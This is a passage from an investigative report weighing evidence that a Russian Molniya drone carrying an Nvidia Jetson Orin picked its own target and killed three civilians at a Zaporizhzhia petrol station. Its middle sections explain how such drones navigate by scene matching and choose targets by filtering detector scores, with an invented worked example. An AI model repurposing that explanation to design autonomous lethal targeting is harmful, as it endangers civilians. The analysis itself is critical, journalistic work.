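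The target each drone in the group headed for could have been better evidence. Drones that can't communicate can't divide targets among themselves, so several with the same software might well head for the same tank, while planners who preset the targets would have had good reason to give each drone a different one. Several drones heading for one tank would still be ambiguous, though, because planners sometimes send more than one drone at an object to make sure it is hit. Meduza does not describe where each drone was heading.

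### Who could still have picked the target

This evidence makes it very unlikely that a person steered the fatal drone in its last seconds. An operator would have needed a cable, a modem or some other link, and several recovered aircraft, some largely intact, show no trace of one. Operator-locked guidance would also have needed a link, so the evidence counts against that too. If the drone had no receiver, nobody could have called it off when people came into view.

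These conclusions cover only what happened after launch. They don't rule out preset guidance, because a drone preset to hit one particular tank would also have crossed the city in radio silence.

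## What does the computer found in the drones show?

Autonomous target selection needs more computing power than preset guidance. In Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. It is more powerful than a drone needs to find one point on the ground, and it costs about as much as a whole Molniya originally did. This is some evidence that the builders wanted the drones to do more than fly to a preset point. But Russian engineers have also put Nvidia's Jetson computers in drones whose operators choose the targets.

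### What a Jetson Orin can do

Nvidia makes the Jetson Orin for machines that have to interpret camera images on the spot, such as warehouse robots and inspection drones. Its main part is a module with an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and memory. Running a neural network consists mostly of simple calculations, and the graphics processor can do many of them at once. The module plugs into a larger carrier board, which connects it to a camera, a power supply and, in a drone, the flight controller.

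The Orin comes in three main versions. The cheapest is the Orin Nano, which Nvidia rates at up to 67 trillion operations a second. In December 2024, Nvidia cut the price of the Nano's developer kit, which consists of a module and its carrier board, to $249. The Orin NX is more expensive and reaches up to 157 trillion operations a second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. The AGX Orin reaches 275 trillion, and its developer kit went on sale at $1,999.

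The accounts of the New York Times article don't name which version of the computer was in the Molniyas. Meduza and The Insider both give a price of a few hundred dollars, which fits the Nano or the NX, but the figure may only be a typical price for the product line.

Even the Nano is fast enough to run an object detector on live video. According to CSIS, another Russian drone, the V2U, reportedly runs a widely used detector called YOLOv5 on a Jetson Orin. The small version of YOLOv5 needs about 16.5 billion operations to process a picture 640 pixels wide. At 30 pictures a second, that is about half a trillion operations a second, less than one per cent of the Nano's rating. The largest standard version needs about 206 billion operations per picture, or roughly six trillion a second.

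Nvidia's ratings are theoretical peaks for low-precision arithmetic and a specially prepared network in which the chip can skip half the calculations, so the Nano's peak with an ordinary network is about 33 trillion calculations a second. Even if an inefficient program got only a tenth of that, the Nano could run the largest YOLOv5 about 16 times a second. A Molniya flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers about a metre and a half between runs, so its detector would have more than 600 chances to find a tank over the last kilometre.

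A fast detector isn't necessarily accurate. A propane tank a kilometre away may cover only a few pixels, and whether the detector recognises it depends on the camera and the training images.

### Identifying the module

People were already speculating in July that Russia was using the Jetson Orin in its drones. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* said at the time that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was inside the recovered Molniya.

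Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed New York Times reporters two guidance systems, according to BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026), which relays an account by The Moscow Times. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) describes the Jetson parts as damaged but recognisable. The reporters photographed the module in each drone. The newspaper then sent photographs of the hardware to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, The Insider reports.

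Nvidia's identification is good evidence of what the parts are, because the company knows its own product and had nothing to gain from finding it in a Russian weapon. But Nvidia could not confirm that the modules had flown in Molniyas, because a photograph can't show where a part came from. The evidence about the computer in the fatal drone comes from statements by Ukrainian officials.

BlackSeaNews reports that the modules were mounted on a circuit board marked "Made in China", which was probably the carrier board. The V2U also has a Chinese carrier board, from Leetop. CSIS gives the model as the A603, while Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, gives it as the A203. If Leetop also supplied the board in the Molniyas, that would be weak evidence that the two drones' guidance systems are related, but the accounts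 don't name that board's maker.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia. It closed its offices there in 2022 and stopped direct sales, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. In a statement about the missile, which HotHardware printed in full, the company described the Jetson Orin as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, with no military purpose. It said many resellers offer used ones and it cannot track them after a sale. It also promised to act against any customer it found breaking US export controls. Nvidia gave much the same reply about the Zaporizhzhia drones.

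TechSpot reports that the US has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) reports that US rules for other countries restrict the powerful accelerators used in data centres but not hardware that runs AI models locally. A trader outside Russia can therefore buy a Jetson Orin openly and send it on to Russia. TechSpot describes smugglers relabelling Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and forwarding it in small parcels through shell companies in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey.

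*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on customs records, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023, including the Jetson TX2, an older model. The total covers all kinds of Nvidia products, so it can't be converted into a number of drones.

A state laboratory or a volunteer workshop could easily buy this module, so finding one in a drone does little to identify who designed the guidance system.

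### The same computer in other weapons

On 12 August, twelve days before the New York Times article, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Russian aircraft launch the missile, which has a range of about 300 kilometres and a 250-kilogram warhead. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) states only that the component "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence. Later accounts made stronger claims. BlackSeaNews, for example, describes a missile that can circle an area and choose targets by itself.

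The missile's module carries clearer markings than any reported from the Molniyas. HotHardware matches the code TE980M-A1 to the Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. The Insider dates the module's manufacture to March 2025 from its markings, while HotHardware gives October 2025. Both dates could come from the same code. Chip makers often print the year followed by the week, so "2510" would mean the tenth week of 2025, in early March, but someone who read the last two digits as a month would get October. Either date is about three years after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, so the module cannot be stock from before the ban.

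Ukraine's public database of foreign parts had nine entries for Nvidia components by mid-November, according to Jackson. The components came from reconnaissance drones, attack drones and the Monokhrom, and some are older Jetsons. Each entry records a type of component, so the number of entries is not a count of weapons.

These finds are most useful for what they reveal about the computer's other jobs:

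| Weapon | Nvidia computer | Evidence of a person's role |
|---|---|---|
| ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone | Jetson TX2 | It carries no warhead, so it has no target to strike |
| Lancet attack drone | A Jetson module | People choose the target at a ground station |
| Shahed-136, modified version | Jetson Orin | A radio modem lets an operator steer it |
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin | Early examples had a phone modem; later ones had none |

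A description of a drone's hardware can overstate how autonomously the drone is used, as with the Lancet. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 kamikaze drone filled with foreign parts* reports that its Jetson computer lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously. But CSIS describes a system in which a reconnaissance drone finds a target, people on the ground select it, and the Lancet receives its coordinates and picture. One Lancet operator said he could switch on an AI aid for the final approach, a form of operator-locked guidance.

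The modified Shahed is an even closer comparison, because it carried an Orin. According to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*, Beskrestnov published photographs of a wreck with a camera, a machine-vision module and a radio modem that let an operator control the drone from up to 150 kilometres away. An investigator who found only the computer in that wreck could easily have wrongly concluded that nobody could steer the drone.

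### Why put one in a Molniya?

The ordinary Molniya already has machine vision. CSIS reports that all mass-produced versions have a basic form of operator-locked guidance, in which the computer follows a moving patch of strong contrast without identifying it as a lorry or a tank. This takes very little computing power. Early Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, which would hardly have paid for a Jetson Orin alone.

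The builders of the Zaporizhzhia drones paid for a computer well beyond the usual equipment. Operator-locked guidance is a poor explanation for it, because cheaper Molniyas already have that capability and these drones had no antenna through which an operator could mark a target. A reconnaissance version, the Molniya-2R, has a more powerful computer for tracking targets and handling large amounts of data. But it sends its imagery over a satellite link, which the recovered drones also appear to have lacked.

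Navigation is harder to rule out as the reason for the computer. The drones had to cross a city without an operator, and investigators found terrain images on the module. Scene matching can run on a much cheaper computer, such as the Susanin module for the Molniya, but a more powerful one could compare more images each second, or use a neural network to recognise a street that looks different in July from how it looked in the satellite photograph. A designer might think it worth a few hundred dollars to reduce the risk of missing the petrol station by 50 metres.

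Familiarity could also explain the choice of computer. Engineers building a small test series tend to use a computer they already know, and the cost of each unit matters less to them than in mass production. If the V2U's developers, or people who had their software, adapted that software for the Molniya, they could have kept the Jetson Orin too, and might have used only the navigation part of the software, at least at first.

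Putting a detector in the drones merely to test it while they flew to a preset point makes little sense, because a Molniya without a radio can't send the results home before it explodes. Carmakers do test driving software this way, by recording what it would have done while a person drives.

A Jetson Orin can navigate and select targets on the same flight, so using it for navigation would not rule out target selection. Builders who wanted the drone to select its own targets would very probably choose a computer of this kind, while builders who wanted only preset guidance might also choose it but had cheaper options. The module is therefore modest evidence of autonomous target selection, and it is stronger evidence about the drone's design than about what happened on any one flight.

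### "The best proof"

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS who studies Russian military AI, seems to have put more weight on the chip. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the New York Times, she called it "the best proof" that Russia is actively testing autonomous targeting. Only those three words are quoted directly and the rest is Staples's paraphrase, so Bondar's claim may have been narrower.

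Bondar is more cautious about such parts in her CSIS report on Russia's drones, published in April. After listing the Nvidia computers found in several Russian drones, she writes that their presence "does not by itself confirm operational autonomy". In her view, the computers do confirm that Russia has the hardware it would need for autonomy.

The two statements are closer than they look, because "best" is relative to the other evidence available. People outside the investigation had mostly officials' statements and wreckage with parts missing. A recognisable computer that its manufacturer has identified is stronger evidence than either. She may also have meant the chip together with the readable files on it, which would be much stronger evidence than the hardware alone.

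Her reported claim is also about a Russian testing programme, which is easier to prove than that a drone chose its own target on one flight. An expensive computer in several Molniyas with no control link is good evidence that somebody was testing a new kind of guidance, even if the fatal drone's target was preset.

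## What did the stored images and code show about how the drone picks a target?

Ukrainian experts say they read terrain images from an unencrypted Jetson Orin, along with code showing which kinds of object the drone's builders had trained it to recognise and attack. A drone could use the images to cross a city without an operator. The code is the strongest evidence of autonomous target selection in the case, since a drone with preset guidance could also have a camera, a Jetson and no antenna. But none of the accounts mentions a flight log, so the code shows what such a drone could choose, not what the fatal drone chose on 6 July.

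### Where the files came from

The accounts disagree about which drone held the module. Meduza places it in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which most readers will take to mean the fatal drone, although many Molniyas struck the city. The Insider reports Jetsons in the wreckage of other Russian drones, then describes unencrypted data on "the module" without specifying which module. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports only that investigators found it "inside the wreckage".

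A fourth version, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, could reconcile these. It says that neither the modules from this attack nor those from intact test drones had any encryption. But about six drones flew in the group, so a module "from this attack" may have come from another drone in the group.

Izvestia Ukraine most clearly separates the finding about the chip from the claim about the deaths. It reports that investigators analysed the chip and concluded that the drones tested in Zaporizhzhia from May to July left the decision to strike to the computer. Air-defence officials said that a drone with "one of these systems" had killed the three people. The Ukrainian phrase could mean one of the two guidance systems that reporters saw, but this is unlikely because Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in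 the New York Times article.

Files from the fatal drone could have survived the explosion. On the smaller Jetson Orins, the software normally sits on a separate drive or memory card, and a memory chip the size of a fingernail can survive even if the board around it is destroyed. The lack of encryption isn't suspicious either, because a Jetson doesn't encrypt its storage unless someone sets that up. The builders of these drones may have seen no need to, or not got round to it.

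Another drone from the same group would be almost as useful as the fatal one for working out what this type could do, because the same people presumably prepared both within hours of each other. A module from May is weaker evidence. CSIS notes that target-recognition software needs continual updates with real-world data, and developers in the middle of a test series tend to change other things too. Even within one group, they might load different software on different drones to compare the results, such as a detector on four and only coordinates on two. The accounts don't include how many modules investigators read or whether the contents matched. Identical files on several drones from the 6 July group would strengthen the case considerably.

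### From the route to the dive

According to the officials' reconstruction, people first program a route. ZN.UA describes the destination as a specific petrol station, while dev.ua describes it as the area of a station. Neither explains how investigators learned the destination. They could have read it directly from a route file, or inferred it from the stored images or from where the drones went.

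On the way, the drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but wind pushes a light aircraft sideways and the error grows with every kilometre. Scene matching corrects this error by comparing the camera view with stored images of the ground that have known coordinates. For example, if the drone estimates that it is above a certain crossroads but the camera picture best fits a spot 80 metres further west, the software shifts the estimate 80 metres west, steers the drone back towards its route, and repeats the comparison further on.

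Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had posted about these drones in July, gave a similar description in a September interview. According to Lenta.ru, citing a Telegram channel, he said such a drone needs no satellite signals because it navigates by camera images.

Terrain images stored in a weapon do not show that it picks its own targets. Molfar and AIN report that Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile also uses scene matching, with an Intel 386, a 1980s processor design that runs at about 25 megahertz. The Molniya's images could still be useful evidence because they show particular places. Images of a route from the front line to this petrol station would link the module to the attack of 6 July, and a close-up of one tank at the end would point to preset guidance. However, no account describes the places in the images.

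Near the station, the object detector becomes important. Its developers have trained it on thousands of pictures. ZN.UA gives "river", "military lorry" and "person" as examples of the categories that such systems learn. In each new camera frame, the detector draws a box around every object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means that the object strongly resembles the training pictures for that class. It also means an 80 per cent chance that the label is right only if someone has tested the detector and adjusted its scores to match how often its labels are right.

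The detector only produces a list of boxes, so another piece of software has to choose one. The drone then dives, and the steering keeps the chosen object in the middle of the picture until impact.

Molfar and AIN argue that removing the operator who confirms the target requires no new hardware or software. If they are right, the code of a drone that waits for confirmation could be almost identical to the code of one that doesn't, so the missing control link is essential to interpreting the code investigators read.

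If the software recognised a gas tank from one kilometre away, a Molniya would reach it in about 40 seconds, which leaves little time to choose a target. One kilometre is the average recognition distance that CSIS gives for Ukrainian drones in combat, so it is only a rough guide to a Russian drone that has a different camera and is looking for gas tanks.

### One camera frame, two kinds of drone

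The numbers in this example are invented. A drone arrives over a petrol station, programmed to attack a propane tank within 50 metres of a set point and to ignore any detection that scores below 0.60. One frame from its camera contains six things of interest.

| Object in the frame | Detector's label | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A, beside the shop | Propane tank | 0.81 | Selected |
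| Tank B, half hidden by a lorry | Propane tank | 0.67 | Eligible, but scores lower than A |
| Water tank on a roof 90 metres from the point | Propane tank | 0.88 | Rejected, outside the area |
| Rubbish bin | Propane tank | 0.34 | Rejected, score too low |
| Lorry | Lorry | 0.93 | Rejected, wrong class |
| Woman standing beside tank A | None | None | No effect |

The code discards every object that has the wrong label, scores too low or lies outside the area, then picks the one with the highest score. Only the two real tanks are left, and the code picks A because it scores 0.81 and B scores 0.67. The people who launched the drone chose the class, the area and the minimum score, but they did not choose tank A. If the lorry driver had parked in front of A instead, B would probably have scored higher than A and the drone would have dived at B.

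The water tank is wrongly labelled a propane tank, with a higher score than anything else given that label, and only the 50-metre limit keeps the drone away from it. With a 100-metre limit, the drone would have attacked somebody's roof. Molfar and AIN doubt that such mistakes would deter an attacker. They think even a 25 per cent error rate hardly matters to someone with enough cheap drones.

The woman's presence does not change the result, because this detector has no class for people. Even if it had one, the drone would still attack unless the Molniya's code had a rule to abandon the dive when a person is nearby. None of the accounts mentions such a rule.

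The software could instead pick the largest object in the frame, the one closest to the programmed point, or the one whose class is ranked most valuable. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone powered by Nvidia*, Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov says the MS001, a version of the Shahed, identifies targets and "selects the highest-value one". People would have to decide beforehand what counts as valuable. The accounts of the Molniya's code don't describe its rule. Investigators may not have found it, or the reporters may have left it out.

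With the same frame, a drone that has preset guidance and carries a photograph of tank B would search for the part of the frame that best matches the photograph. Tank B might score 0.74 despite the lorry, while tank A might score 0.52 because it stands beside a shop and the photograph has a fence in the background. The drone would then dive at tank B because it scored higher.

Tank A would be the wrong target for this drone because somebody picked tank B before the launch, but either tank would be a correct target for the drone with the detector.

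### What investigators can learn from the files

"Code" in these accounts probably covers several things, including the detector's label list, which is usually a short text naming each class. The list is the easiest part to read and the most likely source of the statement about which targets the system could recognise.

A label list can also show what its makers intended the detector to find. The standard free version of YOLOv5, the detector that CSIS associates with the Russian V2U drone, comes already trained to recognise 80 everyday classes, including people, cars and lorries. Finding those classes on a captured drone would show little about anyone's intentions, because they come with the software. But propane tanks aren't among the 80, so if the Molniya's list included them, somebody had collected pictures of propane tanks and trained the detector to find them.

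The list doesn't separate targets from landmarks, however. A river, one of ZN.UA's general examples, would not be a target, but recognising one could help a drone navigate. Meduza and The Insider both write of objects that the system had learned to recognise *and attack*. To show that it had learned to attack them, investigators would need to see how the rest of the program used the labels. They may have done so, or they may have assumed that anything on an attack drone's list was a target.

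**The trained weights** are the millions of numbers the detector learned from its pictures. Nobody can read a target out of them, but investigators could run the detector on photographs of the petrol station, taken from the direction of the drone's approach, and see which objects it marks and how it scores them. This would show whether it can tell a gas tank from a water tank, and which object at the station it would score highest. None of the accounts reports such a test.

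**The settings** would show more precisely how the drone picks a target. In the example, they are the class to attack, the 50-metre limit and the minimum score of 0.60. They would also show whether the builders had included a preset point as a fallback. The accounts mention no settings apart from the destination. Izvestia Ukraine reports that analysis of the chip showed the computer alone decided on the strike, which suggests that investigators had traced the program as far as the part that chooses a target and steers. But its article doesn't describe that part, and investigators could have drawn the same conclusion from a label list and a missing antenna.

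According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), an account from the Norwegian news agency NTB, the Ukrainian military and its investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target. Readable code is the right kind of evidence for that claim, because it concerns how the system works. They would need a flight log to show what happened on a particular flight.

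A log could record when the detector found a tank and with what score, and that the steering switched from the route to the tank a second later. The drone may never have kept such a log, since it had no way to send its records home. But a computer like the Jetson normally writes some records by default, and developers often leave in the recording functions they used for ground tests.

The best evidence would come from the drones that came down intact. If one of them had recorded a detection followed by a turn towards the object, that would prove that this model had selected a target in flight at least once. The fatal drone might still have behaved differently, for example if its detector never found a tank.

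### The wall

Tom's Hardware reports that the fatal drone struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. ZN.UA and Tu.no also describe a collision with a wall. The point of impact can't confirm that the drone chose a target. Tom's Hardware refers to its "chosen target", but only a log could show that it had one when it hit the wall.

The drone's collision with the wall may even count slightly against the idea that it chose its target. A drone steering straight at an object in its camera's view has a clear path, because anything in the way would block the view. Hitting a building suggests that the drone was still on its programmed route, with the tanks out of sight. Scene matching would have done little to help it avoid the building, because an ordinary image taken from above shows where a building stands but not how tall it is.

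This argument isn't strong, because a light aircraft doesn't fly in a perfect line. A gust, or dropping too low in its dive, could have carried the drone into a wall at the edge of the camera's view. The software could also have detected a tank and begun to turn the drone towards it before the building blocked the camera's view. Ukrainian fire might have damaged the drone on its way in, though no account mentions this.

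A less obvious possibility is that the drone hit what it was aiming at. A detector might mistake a water heater or an air-conditioning unit on the outside of a building for a tank, with a high enough score to trigger an attack. Nothing in the accounts suggests that this happened. Investigators with a working copy of the detector could easily check by running it on photographs of the wall.

### How the propane tanks came into it

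The claim that the drone was targeting propane tanks is an inference from the software and the location, because the drone did not hit a tank and there is no log. The experts reportedly found that the system could recognise such tanks, and people had sent the drone to a place where it was likely to find them. ZN.UA and dev.ua write that the exact target was "probably" or "likely" propane, but Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* states without qualification that the drone was "initially targeting propane tanks".

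The strength of the inference depends on what the detector could recognise besides gas tanks. If gas tanks were its only target class, a drone that reached the station could have aimed at something else only by mistake or as a fallback. If it also recognised cars and lorries, there were plenty of other targets on the forecourt, and the software's rule for choosing a target would matter a great deal. In Lenta.ru's report, Beskrestnov says AI-equipped Molniyas carry the parameters of certain buildings and equipment, which sounds broader than gas tanks. But he was speaking two months after the strike and about these drones in general.

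"Propane tank" can mean either a portable gas cylinder or the tank, typically several metres long, that supplies gas for cars at a filling station. ZN.UA's Ukrainian word for the target, *balony*, usually means portable cylinders. A cylinder would be much harder to recognise from the air, so the software would have had less time to find one and turn towards it.

BlackSeaNews, relaying The Moscow Times, reports a different class. Ukrainian experts say that petrol stations themselves are among the targets the Jetsons can recognise. This would change the finding considerably. If the class was "petrol station" and only one station stood near the programmed point, people had already chosen the target and the detector only helped the drone find it, which is close to preset guidance.

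The two versions may not conflict. The drone could have used one class to find the station and the other to pick a tank there. BlackSeaNews's account is also third-hand, and "petrol stations" may have begun as shorthand for the gas tanks at them. Most accounts mention propane, so it was probably on the list. The investigators could remove most of the doubt by publishing the labels and the part of the program that chooses between detections.

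## Who were the sources, and what was checked independently?

Ukrainian officials and specialists supplied nearly all the evidence about how the Zaporizhzhia drones work. New York Times reporters saw two recovered drones, and Nvidia identified the computers in the newspaper's photographs. Neither check covered the drone that killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

### What each source could know

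Colonel Serhiy Minaiev commands the air defence of Zaporizhzhia. His units presumably tracked the drones on 6 July and listened for their signals, so he could know how many came, how they were grouped, and whether anyone heard them transmit. He was well placed to say which group the fatal drone belonged to, but he would have had to rely on others to learn what its code did. Izvestia Ukraine attributes the claim that this drone carried one of the new systems to air-defence officials, not to the people who examined the wreckage. dev.ua and Tu.no quote Minaiev only as warning that in a few years we will be living in a *Terminator* film, which is not evidence about this drone.

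The commander also has a stake in how the attack is explained. Three people died in a city he was defending, and failing to stop a drone that detectors can't pick up is easier to excuse than failing to stop an ordinary one. His stake is a reason to want the recordings, though not a reason to think he invented the radio silence.

The forensic team is the group most likely to have handled the remains of the fatal drone. ZN.UA describes them as experts who studied wreckage from this and other deadly strikes in the city. They could know which parts survived, where each one lay, and whether those parts included a computer or a radio. Neither Meduza nor The Insider names the experts or their laboratory, or attributes a specific finding about this drone to them.

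Those two accounts don't name the Ukrainian drone experts either. The experts could compare wrecks and read the files, but this takes judgement as well as access, because two engineers can disagree about what a program would do in flight. It would help to know whether Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who posted about these drones in early July, was one of them. If he was, his posts and the August finding come partly from the same person and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

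Kateryna Bondar of CSIS had no role in the examination that these accounts describe. Her April CSIS report on Russian drones relies only on open sources, including official documents and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, with interviews of Ukrainian military personnel as a cross-check. For the V2U, the Russian drone she judged probably fully autonomous, she used Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted aircraft. She knows Russian weapons well, but much of the physical evidence behind that knowledge also comes from Ukrainian examiners. Her view of the Zaporizhzhia case is therefore an informed interpretation of the Ukrainian findings and doesn't independently confirm them.

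Nvidia knows its own hardware better than anyone, and could say what the modules were but not where they had been.

### Which claims had an outside check

The claims in the case have had very different amounts of checking.

| Claim | Who makes it | Check from outside Ukraine's government |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone attack killed people in the city on 6 July | Regional governor, emergency service | A Reuters photograph of the aftermath |
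| Two other recovered drones contained computer modules | Ukrainian officials | Reporters saw and photographed both |
| The modules are Jetson Orins | Ukrainian officials | Nvidia, from the photographs |
| The recovered drones had no antenna for an operator | Officials and drone experts | Perhaps the reporters, for the two they saw |
| About six drones flew together without transmitting | Local officials | None reported |
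| A module held terrain images and code for recognising targets | Ukrainian experts | None reported |
| People had sent the fatal drone to that petrol station | Officials and drone experts | None reported |
| The fatal drone had the same kind of guidance | Officials and investigators | None reported |

The reporters' visit is significant evidence. Meduza says they photographed the module inside each of the two drones, and Tu.no adds that the newspaper published pictures of a drone and its module, which engineers can examine. Ukrainian officials chose which drones to show, however, and someone could have staged this by putting two Jetsons in old wrecks. Nothing suggests that this happened, and earlier finds of the same arrangement make it less likely, but Nvidia's answer couldn't have ruled it out.

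The claims about the files matter most and have had the least scrutiny, and news outlets report them differently. Tu.no, which carries a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, describes images and mapping that the drone had made during its flight. Meduza describes terrain images that somebody had loaded into the module. Meduza's version is more likely, because a drone needs stored images to navigate by scene matching, and NTB may have shortened the description too much. If NTB is right, though, investigators have a partial record of at least one flight, which would be much more useful than a set of maps. They could show which version is correct by publishing a few frames.

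The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of exiled Russian open-source investigators, assessed the case within days. Its *Sitrep for August 24-27, 2026* (2026) attributes the report of radio silence to local officials and places the module in the wreckage of "one of the drones". It concludes that this "may be one of the first well-documented examples" of a drone finding a target by itself after an operator has set only the area and the type of target.

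The group was impatient with talk of a "robot war". In its view, software trained on one narrow category only matches the camera image against a template, and a drone trained to find petrol stations can't decide that a passing lorry would be a better target. This opinion is useful because the group had no obvious reason to favour either government, but it was based on the newspaper's description, and the group had no wreckage or code to examine.

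### The missing wreckage

According to Meduza, the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. This may have an innocent explanation. The explosion may have left little that would be informative in a photograph, investigators preparing a criminal case might prefer not to display their evidence, or they may have found no recognisable computer in the debris.

The computers that Ukraine examined may all have come from drones other than the one in the fatal strike. ZN.UA writes that analysis of the wreckage from this strike and others showed that the Russian drones carried Nvidia computers, which would be true even if none of the computers came from this strike. Tu.no reports that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that did not explode when they hit the ground, which would exclude the fatal one.

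The case about the fatal drone rests at least partly on evidence from other drones. Other Molniyas that struck the city had a Jetson and no antenna, and at least one module held code for recognising targets. The fatal drone attacked the same city during the same series of tests, and Ukrainian monitors reportedly heard nothing from its group. The fatal drone was therefore probably the same kind and worked in the same way.

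This is reasonable, but a silent group is weaker evidence of a particular kind of drone than it looks, because ordinary Molniyas are so much more common. Beskrestnov said Ukraine shoots down 30,000 of them a month, or about a thousand a day, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Russia typically launches up to ten of the AI-equipped ones at various times of day.

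Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups of Molniyas reach the city. Ten are of the new kind and silent, and operators steer the other 90. If monitors miss the signals of one piloted group in ten, perhaps because it transmits on an unusual frequency, nine piloted groups will seem silent too. Only ten of the 19 groups that seem silent, just over half, are then of the new kind.

Suppose investigators also find a Jetson and no trace of a radio in the wreckage, and that only one piloted Molniya in 50 would leave wreckage like that. The nine false alarms would fall to about 0.2, and the chance that the drone is of the new kind would rise to 98 per cent. The radio evidence may be stronger than this example implies, because Russia was running its tests at Zaporizhzhia and the new drones probably made up a larger share there. Still, a few identifiable fragments of the fatal drone would strengthen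 the case more than any number of similar drones from other days.

A Molniya that flies in radio silence may not contain a Jetson, since one with the cheaper Susanin module and a preset target could also fly without a radio. None of the accounts describes such an aircraft in the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, but the silent group's lack of radio signals alone doesn't rule it out.

The argument would also weaken if the group of six ran a mix of software, if the two drones that reporters saw came from early in the tests (Meduza doesn't date them), or if air-defence crews matched the explosion to the wrong wave.

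The drones recovered intact may also be unrepresentative. A drone that comes down whole has failed in some way, perhaps only in its fuse, but perhaps in its search for a target. Investigators can learn from its files how its makers meant it to work, but less about how well it worked.

Recovering a drone intact was also dangerous. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) cites Beskrestnov's report that an intercepted example had a separate circuit to detonate it if anyone opened its top cover. The builders may have left the computer unencrypted because they trusted this trap to destroy the drone before anyone could examine it. Because of the trap, outsiders who want to repeat the examination need a drone that Ukrainian bomb-disposal teams have already made safe, so they depend on Ukraine for access as well as for the findings.

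Investigators could narrow the gap by publishing photographs of the fragments, with the place and date of recovery. If a piece of the module or its circuit board is among them, Nvidia could try to identify it, as it did with the others.

### What Ukraine stood to gain

Ukraine has reasons to want this story told. It wants tighter controls on the Western electronics that reach Russian weapons, and an American chip in a drone that killed a student is more persuasive than customs data. CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems and traced more than half to companies headquartered in the United States. The story also supports Ukraine's requests for air defence and makes Russia look reckless in a new way.

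However, Ukraine's own forces are testing, in Russian-annexed Crimea, systems that select targets independently. Meduza attributes this to Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister (not Ivan Fedorov, the regional governor). The Ukrainian government therefore probably has mixed feelings about a scandal over machines that choose what to hit. Disclosing that the Jetson was unencrypted also gave Russia a reason to encrypt the next one, which would deprive Ukrainian experts of their best source of information about these drones.

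Ukrainian sources have also passed up easy opportunities to exaggerate Russian AI. According to CSIS, Ukrainian examiners who took apart the Orion, a large Russian reconnaissance and strike drone, found none of the advanced onboard computing that AI usually requires. Ukrainian military personnel told CSIS that they could not confirm Russia had ever used the software that Kronshtadt, the Orion's manufacturer, had promoted for coordinating drone swarms.

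The timing is the best evidence against the suspicion that somebody built the story around the deaths. Beskrestnov first posted about these drones five days before anyone died at the petrol station. The day after the deaths, he told Radio NV that such drones were attacking Zaporizhzhia and the Dnipro hydroelectric station. NV's account of the interview doesn't mention the petrol station. Euromaidan Press's report of 9 July, in which Ivan Fedorov announced that Ukraine had shot down one of the new drones, doesn't mention it either.

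Officials did not publicly link the deaths to the new weapon that week, which would have been the best time to use them for publicity. Their silence is evidence of good faith. It also suggests that nobody thought the link obvious at the time, or at least that nobody was ready to announce it. The connection between this drone and these deaths therefore depends heavily on what investigators worked out over the next seven weeks.

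### Russia's response

Searches in Russian and English found no official Russian response to the New York Times finding. Russia's defence ministry would have had reasons to keep quiet about both a secret test and civilian deaths, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

Before the strike, on the evening of 1 July, one Russian outlet welcomed the technology. Life.ru (2026), a news site that declares financial support from Russia's digital development ministry, published *Без связи и контроля извне*. It relayed Beskrestnov's description of a Molniya without a control antenna, disputing none of it, and presented it as a complaint from the enemy and proof that Russian industry was making drones more effective and harder to jam. Its only sources for the design were Ukrainian posts passed on by Telegram channels, so the article can't count as a Russian admission. It does show that Russia might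 have reasons not to deny the technology. According to Euromaidan Press, the state corporation Rostec had offered the Molniya for export at an exhibition in Belarus in June, and a reputation for clever guidance is unlikely to deter buyers.

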